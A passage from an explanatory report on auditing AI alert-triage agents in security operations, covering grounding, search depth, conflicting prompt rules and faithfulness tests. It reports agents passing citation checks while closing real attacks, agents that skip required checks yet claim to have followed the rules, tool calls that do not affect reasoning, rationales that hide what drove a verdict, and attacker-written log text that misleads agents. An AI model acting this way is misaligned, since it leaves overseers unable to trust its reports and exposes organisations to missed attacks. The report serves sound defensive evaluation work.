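The closures did not rest on invented events, but some may have rested on false descriptions of real ones, because Canale checked the events' identifiers and not each statement about them. On real attacks, 56% of the events that flash-lite cited belonged to the attack, as did 68% of those that Gemini 4 cited.

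A model trained to cite well can still close alerts about attacks. Canale trained a small model with a reward that rose when it cited an attack's own events and fell when it cited events outside the evidence. Afterwards, 99% of the events it cited on attacks were the attack's own, yet it closed 16% of the alerts about attacks. Another version was trained without certain types of attack. On those types, 100% of the events it cited were the attack's own, yet it closed 86% of the alerts. In other training runs, it closed fewer, down to 43%. These citation figures cover all the events that a model cited, so they don't show what it cited in the alerts it closed.

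The range of 31% to 44% comes from one simulated period with 39 detected attack cases. More than half of the alerts were about real attacks, so the rate in a working SOC could be quite different. The experiment does show that an agent can pass a citation check and still close a large share of the attack cases it receives.

### Limiting what the model can close

Canale also tested fixed rules that restrict the model. The simplest version let it close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. With flash-lite, lost attack cases fell from 17 to 11, while false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

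A complete redesign did much better. It used detection rules tuned to the company and treated the people, devices and services connected with a suspicious event as more suspicious too. Rare, severe signals and all alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 could close the rest, but only if its confidence was at least 0.9.

Over three simulated periods, this system detected 127 of 209 attack cases. Of those 127, 102 were certain to reach analysts and 25 depended on Gemini 4, which lost none of them. It still cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new simulations, it lost four attack cases.

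The rules account for only part of the improvement. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that remained open, because the redesigned detection raised alerts on several connected people or machines. When Canale removed the limits on closing, Gemini 4 lost four of the 127 cases, still a far smaller share than the 12 of 39 in the original experiment. Canale's comparison found that the largest improvement came from the detection stage. The same model can therefore lose almost a third of detected attacks or almost none, depending on the system around it, and a grounding score would not measure this difference.

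The redesigned system was also much weaker on unfamiliar attacks. It detected 14 of the 81 cases whose attack types Canale had kept out of the tuning, compared with 113 of the other 128 cases. A review of rationales would not find the 67 missed cases, because they never raised an alert.

### When the logs are wrong

A claim can match the log exactly and still be false if the log is wrong. During the first shift of the experiment with TORA and VERA, VERA compared two records of the same domain lookups. The intrusion detection system that raised the alerts recorded that a malicious domain resolved, meaning that the lookup returned an address, but a separate network log recorded at almost the same time that the domain did not exist. Eyes on the Glass reports this disagreement in 6 of the 16 escalated cases.

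The count is uncertain. VERA's report lists eight cases, while Eyes on the Glass's *Third shift* mentions only two from the first round of the experiment.

TORA treated a successful domain lookup as a sign that malware had reached its control server, and based its confidence partly on that. On the finance workstation, TORA linked the infection to the address recorded for the domain, but VERA found the malicious traffic going to another server. A reviewer checking TORA's rationale would have marked "the domain resolved" as supported, because the alert recorded it. VERA still judged the escalation correct, so the error affected the confidence score and the account of the attack more than the verdict.

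VERA suggested three causes. The software that converts raw records into alerts might have a fault, the two sensors might have seen answers from different servers, or the attacker might have been switching the domain on and off. Once the mismatch had appeared in at least five cases on the third shift, VERA proposed that a security filter had blocked the domain after one sensor had recorded the original answer.

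All of these explanations assume a real network, but VERA's data came from a random generator. The two records may disagree because the generator produced them independently, and Teheran did not design the mismatch into the alerts. The episode therefore illustrates how a bad record can affect a rationale, but it is not evidence of how often real sensors disagree.

In a live SOC, a reviewer should look for a second record of any fact the verdict depends on. If the two records conflict, the reviewer should treat the claim as disputed, not supported. The SOC can also test its sensors by looking up a harmless domain and comparing what each sensor records.

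### Text written by the attacker

Some log fields contain text chosen by the person whose activity the log records. An attacker may use these fields to give a plausible innocent explanation for the activity. An agent that repeats the explanation will pass the grounding check, because the words are in the log.

In Canale's simulation, text of this kind led Gemini 4 to close 17% of the attack cases that it had otherwise kept open. Instructing the model to treat log fields as data and not as commands does not prevent this, because the text contains a false explanation rather than a command. The redesigned system did better. It missed none of the seven attacks tested in this way, because at least one alert in each attack stayed open despite the attacker's text.

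The reviewer can split a claim based on such text again, into the claim that the log contains the explanation and the claim that the explanation is true. The log supports the first, but the second needs a source that the person under suspicion could not have written, such as a record kept by another team or a call to the account's owner. If the trace contains no independent source, the reviewer should mark the second claim as absent. The SOC can help by listing in advance the log fields that an outsider or an ordinary user can fill in.

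## Checking whether the agent searched far enough before deciding

A verdict can be unjustified even when every claim in its rationale is grounded. Suppose the agent had closed the alert about the payroll clerk's sign-in from Lisbon because the password was correct and the clerk approved the prompt at 02:15. Both facts are in the logs, but an attacker who had stolen the password and sent prompts until the clerk gave in would leave the same two records. The mailbox log could have distinguished a genuine sign-in from an attack, but the agent never opened it.

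One record is often not enough to establish what an attacker did. For *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and identified which log records would prove each of the attacker's actions. With every log available, 70.1% of the actions needed at least two records. For example, one record might show that a process created a file but identify the process only by number, while another links that number to a program. When eleven models investigated ten of these attacks, they retrieved on average enough evidence for 44.3% of the provable actions.

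### Why closing needs more evidence than escalating

With the 0.5% threshold from the earlier cost example, an agent can escalate an alert without searching if the alert has a 2% chance of being an attack. To close the alert, the agent needs evidence that brings the chance below 0.5%.

How much an empty search helps depends on how often it would have found something had the alert been an attack. Call that share *d*, call the starting chance of an attack *p*, and assume that the search never finds anything suspicious behind a benign alert. After an empty search, the chance of an attack is

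*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 2%, a search that would expose half of all attacks but finds nothing lowers the chance of an attack to 1.0%, which is still twice the threshold. If the search would expose 80% of attacks, the chance falls to 0.4% and the agent can close the alert. The search would need to expose about 75% of attacks to reach the threshold. Running a similar search again barely helps, because it will miss mostly the same attacks.

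### What a reviewer can measure

A SOC rarely knows *d*, but a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can still measure how far the agent searched. The table applies six measures to the invented example from the grounding check, in which the agent closed the alert after querying the sign-in log, the travel calendar, the prompt log and six minutes of the mailbox log. In this example, the SOC requires five pieces of context for an unusual sign-in: sign-in history, prompts, travel, the reputation of the address, and a day of mailbox changes.

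| Measure | How to compute it | Result for the Lisbon closure |
|---|---|---|
| Searches made | Count the queries, leaving out repeats | 4 |
| Share returning records | Divide the queries that returned an entry by all queries | 2 of 4 (one was empty, one failed) |
| Time window | Note the period searched in each log | 30 days of sign-ins, 6 minutes of mailbox changes |
| Machines and accounts covered | Compare those searched with those the activity could have touched | The clerk's account, but no others used from the same address |
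| Required context | Count the items on the SOC's list that the agent retrieved | 2 of 5 |
| Effort ratio | Divide average searches before closing by average searches before escalating | Needs many alerts |

An effort ratio of 2 means the agent searches twice as much before closing an alert as before escalating one. The reviewer should compute it separately for each kind of alert. Otherwise, a kind of alert that takes many searches and is usually escalated would lower the ratio even if the agent closed alerts carefully.

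The time window needs particular care because an agent can decide within seconds. If it closed the Lisbon alert at 02:16, no search could have found a forwarding rule that appeared at 02:21. A SOC that wants the agent to check what happened after a sign-in has to make it wait or search again later.

All six measures should come from the trace. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0% of the provable actions, so counting citations would have underestimated what the models had retrieved.

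*CHI-Bench* (2026) has already measured required context in healthcare administration. It reports that agents opened on average 29.3% of the handbook policies that a case called for. In cases where the agent wrote something that contradicted the policy, the share was 66.4%. An agent can therefore retrieve the right document and still fail to use it properly.

### ALERT-BENCH

The most direct evidence on how triage agents search comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test by Tsegai and colleagues. They replayed four days of recorded logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM platform and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. The attack produced 225 of these, nearly all from an attacker probing a web server by guessing directory names (126 alerts) or scanning WordPress for weaknesses (94). The other 1,022 alerts were benign and mostly came from successful mail logins and ordinary network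 traffic.

The agent started with only a single alert. It could search for related alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an address or user name, count alerts, and look for unusual patterns. The researchers compared five ways of organising this work, all on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

| Approach | How the agent works | Tool calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 |
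| ReAct | Reads each result before choosing the next search | 5 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 5 in each |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 10 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, the lowest share of any approach. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert and closed 70.2%, partly because its self-review overturned correct verdicts.

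The agents were much more likely to close an attack alert when their searches found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Further searching often led to worse decisions. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

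These are correlations, and attacks that leave few records may simply be harder to recognise. But the agents' choice of searches probably also caused some of the misses. Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for 120 of the attack alerts, and they escalated similar numbers of them (85 and 79). ReAct did worse overall largely because it ended up with no records more often.

The agents also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating one. The effort ratio ranged from 0.86 to 1.25 across the five approaches. In four of them, the agent made fewer searches that returned records before closing than before escalating. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating. Some of that gap may arise because benign alerts have fewer relevant records to find, so the total number of searches is the fairer measure of effort.

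### Why accuracy hides the problem

Across the five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records at all. They were right in 937 cases, or 82%. Attacks made up 18.4% of these closures and 18.0% of the whole sample, so an agent that closed alerts at random would have done about as well.

This problem did not show up in the benign alerts, where agents closed nearly the same share whether or not a search found records (a difference of at most 2.8 percentage points). Closing alerts after an empty search would look even better in a SOC with fewer attacks. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a real SOC in which only 0.01% of network alerts were linked to true attacks. An agent that closed every network alert there after one useless search would be right 99.99% of the time.

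Good outcomes also hide skipped checks outside security operations. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a ReAct agent handled customer requests under company rules. In tasks it completed successfully, it made 25.4% of its changes to airline records and 47.6% of its changes to retail records without first doing a lookup that the rules required.

Models newer than GPT-4.1 also stop early. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) set 175 tasks in which an agent had to complete certain checks and then take no action, much as a triage agent should complete its checks before closing an alert. Claude Opus 5 stopped before finishing the checks in 35% to 37% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 30% to 35%, depending on the software around the model. The tasks came from fields such as customer service and healthcare, so the rates for triage could be quite different.

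### A written standard for closing

A SOC can write down what an agent must have before it closes an alert:

> The agent should close an alert only if a reliable record shows a benign cause for everything suspicious in the alert, or if every search listed for that kind of alert ran correctly and found no sign of an attack. Otherwise, the agent should escalate the alert, or hold it and name what is missing.

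The benign cause has to explain the whole alert. A calendar entry for a trip to Lisbon would explain the location of the clerk's sign-in, but not the two refused prompts or the forwarding rule. A record is reliable if the person under suspicion could not have written it.

Tsegai and colleagues gave a similar rule to the system they built after their study. By contrast, *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that escalates an alert if any of its specialised checks indicates that it should, but places alerts with "insufficient evidence" in a category that needs no action. Under the standard above, the agent would hold or escalate those alerts.

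The difficult part is writing the list of searches. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) used fixed sequences of searches based on experts' procedures, with separate sequences for account takeover, phishing, malware and data loss. An experienced SOC could likewise start from its own investigators' procedures, then check that each search separates attacks from harmless activity.

### Which context settles intent

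MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, has studied this problem for detection rules. It calls a technique ambiguous when the activity that a defender can observe is not enough to show whether the intent was malicious. Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, divide the context that can settle the question into three kinds, which apply to the Lisbon sign-in as follows:

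- **Technique-level context** covers who acted, what they did, when and where. The agent would check the account's privileges, the device, the hour and the clerk's past locations.
- **Chain-level context** covers what happened before, after or at the same time. Here that means the refused prompts and the forwarding rule.
- **Peripheral context** comes from outside the network, such as a report that attackers are targeting payroll staff.

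Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, turned this into a method for finding the smallest set of logs needed to distinguish malicious from benign use. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which was behind the research, gives the steps in *Minimum Telemetry Requirements*. Analysts first write down the malicious and benign uses of a technique and identify how they differ. They then find the logs that record those differences, drop any that add nothing, and test the remaining set with simulated attacks. The resulting table lists the exact fields to use and shows which logs are useful only in combination with others. A SOC could use the same table as its list of required searches.

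People often compress files into archives, so one new archive is weak evidence of malicious intent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Archive Collected Data* proposes a rule that detects five or more archiving events within ten minutes, because people rarely work that fast without a script. An agent triaging an alert about an archive should therefore count the others created around the same time.

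However, MITRE designed this rule to raise alerts, and a SOC can't simply reverse it to close them. An attacker may need only one archive to steal a database. A count below five removes one sign of an attack, but the agent still needs to find out what was in the archive and where it went.

The research also shows which searches to leave off a list. For alerts about scripts, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Execution via Scripting Languages* ranks logs of the script's full content highest, followed by logs of the command that started it. It describes network logs as effectively irrelevant to detecting the script, since the script runs entirely on the machine. An agent that searched only network logs could report thousands of records without finding out what the script did.

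### What a stricter standard costs

A stricter standard sends more alerts to investigators. Tsegai and colleagues' own system, which uses separate agents to investigate, challenge and judge, escalated 18.4% of the alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five approaches. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. Only 12 of its 230 escalations were benign, so almost all the extra work was worthwhile.

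A working SOC should expect a strict standard to produce more false alarms than it did in this sample. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the sample's 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The system's instructions also included a note that, in alerts about scanning, the request itself may be the only evidence, which suited a sample made up largely of scanning. Where the same rule fires on both attacks and routine work, a strict standard will escalate many more benign alerts.

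If the standard moved five of a SOC's 50 daily alerts from closed to escalated, and each took the 75 minutes reported in Prophet Security's survey, investigators would have more than six extra hours of work a day. Tsegai and colleagues' system cost about 11 cents per alert to run. It therefore makes sense for the agent to retry failed queries and finish the list before it escalates an alert for missing evidence.

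More searching can also turn up more harmless activity that looks suspicious. Amouyal and colleagues tested agents in simulated companies. The agents found 82% to 88% of the signs of an attack, but 28% to 39% of what they reported was unrelated to the attack.

### Searches that only satisfy the list

An agent can also complete a checklist without using what it finds. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes search agents trained with rewards for correct answers and properly formatted tool calls. Some learned to make calls whose results had no effect on their reasoning. A triage agent trained to complete a checklist could learn to do the same.

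Instructions alone may not stop an agent from acting without evidence. Lin and colleagues warned three models that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe, but the warning had no clear effect on how often they acted without that evidence. When the researchers added irrelevant records, the models made about one more search per task but showed no clear increase in restraint. An agent's own report that it followed the rules is not much use either. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) found that agents that had skipped required checks, or acted against the results, nearly always reported that they had followed the rules.

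Software outside the model should therefore decide whether the agent has met the standard. It can stop the agent from closing an alert until the trace shows that each required query ran without an error, on the right account and over the full time window. The SOC can test this control by switching off a log source and checking that the affected alerts stay open. *What Is Fail Toward a Human?*, from the vendor D3 Security, recommends this test to buyers.

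A human or model reviewer still has to judge whether the queries were any good. One useful test is to ask what result would have changed the verdict. In a second attack scenario, Tsegai and colleagues' system missed one attack alert, about a request in a sweep of guessed web addresses. The agent searched for the exact path in the request, which the attacker had tried only once, so it found only the original alert. That query would have returned almost nothing whether the request was an attack or a visitor's typo. A search for other requests from the same sender could have distinguished the two.

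## Testing whether the stated reasons led to the verdict

An agent can get its facts right, search far enough and still log a rationale that does not account for its verdict. The reviewer needs to check whether the verdict follows from the stated reasons under the SOC's rules, and whether those reasons led the agent to that verdict. The reviewer can do the first check from the record, but usually has to run the agent again for the second.

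Suppose the agent escalates the payroll clerk's sign-in from Lisbon, citing the refused prompts and the forwarding rule. Those reasons justify the escalation. But if the agent would have closed the same alert for a warehouse clerk, the payroll clerk's job influenced the verdict and the agent left it out of its rationale.

### Four alerts from one machine

TORA, the triage agent in Teheran's experiment, received four alerts from the same unidentified machine during its first shift. Each was for a lookup of a malicious domain. The alerts did not include who owned the machine, how critical it was, or whether it was in production. Teheran had designed all four to be held.

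Eyes on the Glass compares TORA's verdicts on a series of alerts about one machine. On 24 March 2026, the machine looked up a domain that 8 of 60 threat-intelligence sources rated malicious. TORA held the alert, with 42% confidence in its verdict. Two days later, the machine looked up a domain that 38 of 60 sources linked to Cobalt Strike, a testing tool that attackers often use to control compromised machines. TORA escalated that alert, with 72% confidence. It also escalated the last two alerts, on 27 March, although neither domain resolved to an address.

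Two rules in TORA's prompt applied to these alerts. One required it to hold an alert when essential context was missing. The other required it to escalate when it had a specific hypothesis and at least 60% confidence, although Teheran had not yet tested whether TORA's confidence scores were calibrated. The prompt gave neither rule priority.

| | Confidence below 60% | Confidence of 60% or more, with a specific hypothesis |
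|---|---|---|
| **Context complete** | Neither rule applies | Escalate |
| **Context missing** | Hold (the alert with 8 sources) | Hold and escalate (the alert with 38 sources) |

In all three escalated cases, TORA noted the conflict in its rationale and then followed the escalation rule. A reviewer who read only one of these rationales could approve it because the alert met the conditions for escalation, or reject it because the alert also met the condition for a hold. Either decision would be consistent with the rules, because the prompt mistakenly supported two verdicts for the same alert.

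### Comparing like cases

The conflict became obvious when Teheran put the alerts side by side. A reviewer can do the same by grouping alerts that match on the fields the rules depend on and looking for different verdicts within a group. For each pair of alerts with different verdicts, the reviewer lists the remaining differences and checks whether any written rule makes them relevant.

The alerts of 24 and 26 March came from the same machine, lacked the same fields and involved domains that resolved. The most obvious difference was the number of sources, 8 against 38. The prompt had no rule that enough sources could make up for missing context, so the agent was in effect applying an escalation threshold that nobody had written.

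The two alerts also involved different domains and attack tools, so the comparison does not show that the number of sources was the only cause. Teheran concluded from the second shift that the threshold did not depend only on source count. Rerunning the 26 March alert with only the source count changed, from 38 to 8, would isolate its effect.

A SOC can find some conflicts between rules before any alerts arrive by writing each rule as a set of conditions and having a program list the verdicts for every combination of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce only 1,024 combinations, so the program can check them all and flag any that lead to two verdicts or none.

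### The rewritten prompt

TORA made the same mistake on six alerts over its first two shifts. *Shift 5* from Eyes on the Glass describes Teheran's fix. TORA keeps the 60% threshold but now has to check the context before it considers its confidence.

The new prompt divides context into three areas: the machine, the user and the network. TORA must hold the alert unless at least two areas contain useful information and it can form a specific hypothesis from them without threat intelligence. Threat intelligence can strengthen the hypothesis afterwards. Teheran also rewrote an instruction to escalate when in doubt, because TORA had been applying it to missing records as well as ambiguous evidence. VERA, the agent that investigates escalations, has no tools for filling gaps in the SOC's inventory.

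On the fifth shift, in April, TORA held four alerts from the same unidentified machine. Eyes on the Glass (2026) reports that 45 of 60 sources supported two of these alerts and 38 of 60 supported another. On the next shift, TORA held five alerts from a second unidentified machine. *TORA — Shift 6 in Review* (Eyes on the Glass, 2026) reports that one of them involved the same Cobalt Strike domain as the alert of 26 March, again with 38 of 60 sources and no information about the machine or its user. TORA had escalated the March alert but held this nearly identical one, which is good evidence that the new order of checks worked.

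The two shifts tested only part of the prompt, because fixed rules, such as one that escalates any alert from a critical machine, forced all 12 escalations on the fifth shift and all 6 on the sixth. Neither shift therefore showed whether TORA would still escalate an alert on its own judgement when the context was adequate and no fixed rule applied.

Whether TORA should hold these alerts at all is also debatable. In the earlier cost example, escalation was worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeded 0.5%, and the chance is probably well above that for a lookup that 38 sources link to Cobalt Strike. TORA wrote in its log for the fifth shift that if the machine was in production, warnings about it had gone uninvestigated for four days. Holding an alert makes sense if someone identifies the machine quickly. The log for the sixth shift lists two checks, of the inventory and of the address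 assignment records, that would have supplied the missing information in all five cases. A SOC with a similar rule should run such checks automatically and set a time limit, after which the alert goes to an investigator.

### An audit without the agent's memory

Teheran uses a script to work out the verdict each alert's fields call for and compare it with TORA's. On the fifth shift, the script's verdict was to hold an alert from the unidentified machine, but TORA escalated it.

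TORA had searched its memory of the current shift and found that the same domain had appeared a day earlier on a compromised finance workstation. A fixed rule forces escalation when a domain appears on several machines. The script could not apply that rule because it read only the alert, and the alert's count of earlier lookups went back only to the start of the shift.

Teheran calls both verdicts correct because the script and the agent had different information. But an audit is supposed to judge the agent on the information the agent had, and on that basis only the escalation followed the rules. The script's objection was a false alarm. To avoid such false alarms, the SOC can save a copy of the agent's memory with each trace at the moment the agent gives its verdict. A later copy won't work because it may contain information from alerts that arrived after the verdict.

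The reviewer should also check the log's summary of what was missing. For another alert that day, the summary listed one missing field when there were at least seven.

### Clear rules, misapplied

Agents also break clear rules. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied this in simulated poker games. For each decision, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even, the rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the estimate was below the break-even figure, raise if it was more than five percentage points above, and otherwise call. In one hand, the model estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7% to break even. Under the rule, it should have raised, but it called, explaining that the hand had marginal strength.

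There were 218 such errors in 1,928 decisions, and all but one were more cautious than the rule. In a follow-up run, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the error rate from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. A reviewer of triage verdicts should likewise record the direction of each error, because an agent whose errors favour closing alerts is more dangerous than one whose errors favour escalation.

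This check works best when the agent logs its inputs, the rule it applied and its verdict in separate fields, so that a program can recalculate the verdict. Wang also compared Haiku's stated decisions with its actions. The two appeared to conflict in 26.4% of cases when software extracted the decision from ordinary prose, but in 0.7% when the decision had its own labelled field. Most of the apparent conflicts arose because the software misread sentences that mentioned several possible actions.

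### Why a consistent agent can still be wrong

An agent can judge similar cases consistently and still get them all wrong. On its first shift, TORA gave sufficiently important staging servers the same severity as production servers. Eyes on the Glass quotes a log entry in which TORA conceded that it was applying this judgement consistently, which did not make it correct. Comparing similar cases would not have revealed a mistake, because the verdicts all agreed.

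Bad data can make a triage agent overconfident. Eyes on the Glass' *Shift 6* (2026) points out that if the sensor TORA relies on records domains as having resolved when they didn't, TORA's confidence will be too high every time.

Repeating a run on the same alert measures whether the verdict is stable, not whether it is right. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B explained code that generates random numbers from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs, usually as 2 to 9, so an evaluator who measured only agreement between runs would have rated a wrong answer as highly reliable.

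Testing what drove a verdict requires repeat runs. If an agent escalates an alert with probability *q* on each run and otherwise closes it, the chance that two runs give different verdicts is 2*q*(1 − *q*). When *q* is 90%, a reviewer who changes one field and reruns the alert once will see a different verdict 18% of the time, even if the field has no effect.

### Three tests of faithfulness

To test whether a rationale is faithful to what drove the verdict, reviewers can change what the agent sees and watch what happens:

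- **Change one field and rerun.** Run the original and the edited alert many times. The effect of the edit is the share of original runs that end in escalation minus the share of edited runs that do.
- **Remove the evidence that the rationale calls decisive.** The flip rate is the number of alerts whose verdict changes divided by the number tested. The reverse test keeps only the cited evidence and counts how many verdicts stay the same.
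- **Add an irrelevant cue.** The acknowledgement rate is the number of influenced verdicts whose rationale mentions the cue, divided by the number of influenced verdicts.

For the payroll clerk's alert, suppose that the rationale gives only the refused prompts and the forwarding rule as its reasons. A reviewer runs five versions of the alert 30 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the alert | Escalated |
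|---|---|
| Original | 29 of 30 |
| Clerk approved the first prompt; no refusals | 28 of 30 |
| No forwarding rule | 27 of 30 |
| Neither refusals nor a forwarding rule | 25 of 30 |
| Original evidence, but the clerk works in the warehouse | 6 of 30 |

Removing both stated reasons lowers the escalation rate by 4 in 30, or 13 percentage points. Changing the clerk's department lowers it by 23 in 30, or 77 points. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less. By that standard, the department affected the verdict and the two stated reasons did not. The rationale is unfaithful, and the agent would usually close an alert about a warehouse clerk whose account showed the same signs of takeover.

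The fourth version covers cases where either of two reasons is enough on its own to produce the verdict. Removing just one would then leave the verdict unchanged, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

For the cue test, suppose the reviewer adds the comment "probably nothing" to 200 alerts that the agent had escalated. The agent then closes 40 of them and mentions the comment in 10 of its rationales for closing them. The acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25%. If the agent also closes 5 of the 200 when the reviewer reruns them unchanged, about 5 of the 40 closures were probably due to chance.

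These tests are too expensive to run on every alert. Tsegai and colleagues' triage system cost 11 cents per alert, and at that rate the 150 runs in the table would cost $16.50. Reading the model's internal activity is not a proven alternative. Karvonen and colleagues gave one model three tools for reading another model's internal activity, and none helped it predict which edits would change that model's behaviour. A SOC can test a sample from each category of alert and repeat the tests when it changes the model or the prompt.

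### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers have mostly studied whether a model's stated reasons led to its answer by planting cues in multiple-choice questions. In the best-known early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered answer options to favour a particular choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured option but never mentioned the reordering. When the favoured option was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

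Those models lacked the long training in reasoning that newer ones receive. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) concludes from this study that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

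Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version of the experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

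The newer figures are higher, but the experiments differed too much to show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 was in both and had an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, and the two experiments judged acknowledgements differently. Applying another judging method to Young's data raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Each question ran only once with each hint, so some of the "influenced" answers may have changed by chance. An acknowledgement rate from one experiment is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a triage agent with different cues.

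Models acknowledged a hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the answer they had chosen in an earlier conversation. Alerts often come with a cue similar to the second hint, the verdict on an earlier alert of the same kind. That verdict may be relevant, but the rationale should mention it if it affected the new verdict. A SOC could start testing this by changing the earlier verdict from "closed" to "escalated" and rerunning the alert.

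Young also searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The gap may overstate how much the final answers conceal, because mentioning a hint is weaker than acknowledging reliance on it, and the questions asked for a choice of answer rather than a full account of the reasons. Still, the rationale in a SOC's log is closer to a final answer than to the hidden reasoning, so the SOC should keep that reasoning where the vendor makes it available.

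Unmentioned factors can also affect decisions when nobody has planted a hint. In a loan-approval experiment, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found three factors in a reasoning model and three in an ordinary model that affected decisions but rarely appeared in the explanations. The reasoning model favoured female applicants, while the ordinary one favoured formal writing. An agent in a SOC might similarly trust a well-written explanation from an employee more than a clumsy one.

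Agents that do long investigations may give more faithful reasons for their verdicts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. But it also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent that recognises a familiar kind of alert at once may need very little of the rationale it then writes.

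### Removing the cited evidence

Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tried the removal test on a security task in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*. They had GPT-4o classify messages between industrial devices as normal or critical. Each message was a short string of fields, such as the type of command and the time since the previous message. In a second call, the model listed the fields that supported the verdict.

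Keeping only the cited fields preserved 95.64% of the verdicts, and removing them changed 73.15%. This is reasonable evidence that the cited fields mattered, even though the model chose them after the verdict. However, removing the cited fields changed 95.27% of the critical verdicts and only 44.19% of the normal ones.

Traffic may look normal because nothing in it is suspicious, and removing an ordinary field does not make it suspicious. That result therefore does not mean that more than half of the normal verdicts had false explanations. It does mean that the removal test is better suited to escalations. To test a closure, the reviewer should replace the reassuring fact with a worrying one. For example, if the agent closed the Lisbon alert because the calendar showed a trip, the reviewer can change the calendar to show the clerk at work in Leeds.

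Kong and colleagues also asked the model to suggest one change that would reverse each verdict. The suggested changes worked only 23.43% of the time, so asking an agent what would have changed its verdict can't replace making the change and checking the result.

A rationale can appear to have passed such a test when it has not. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shortens explanations to three to five "decision-critical" points. It selects them by calculating how sensitive a model's prediction is to small changes in each step, then trains other models on the shortened explanations. This sensitivity may not match the effect of removing a step, and it is calculated for the original model, not the ones that triage alerts. The short explanations may save time, but the SOC would still have to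 test whether they are faithful.

### Are the edited alerts realistic?

A common objection to all these tests is that an edited alert may be unlike anything the agent would meet in practice. The agent's verdict might then change because the alert is strange, rather than because the edited fact mattered. For instance, deleting a machine's criticality from one of TORA's alerts could trigger the rule about missing context whatever the original value was, so replacing "critical" with "low" would be a better test.

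Edits can also create contradictions. If the reviewer removes the forwarding rule from the mailbox log but leaves the forwarded messages in another log, the agent may escalate because the records conflict. The edit has to cover every log the agent could search, so in practice the reviewer has to work on a copy of the data. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, the paper on money-laundering alerts, proposes limiting the number of edits and rejecting impossible ones, such as negative amounts or inconsistent times. It also checks that the verdict stays the same after changes that should not matter, such as reordering equivalent transactions.

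Random deletions help separate the effect of the cited evidence from the effect of having less data. *TRIAGE* (2026) used this control with a system that predicts medical risks. For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased measurements cited in the rationale and reran the prediction, then did the same with an equal number of measurements chosen at random. Random deletion hardly affected agreement with the original predictions, but deleting all the cited measurements reduced agreement to below chance, so the system was evidently responding to what those measurements contained.

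Some failures will still come from errors in the test. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested systems that match patients to clinical trials, rewriting patient records to remove the stated obstacle to enrolment. Several language models often failed to change their decisions, even when their rationales were plausible. But for a system that decided by formal rules, most failures came from errors in rewriting or reading the patient's record. A reviewer should therefore check the edited alert before attributing a failure to the agent.

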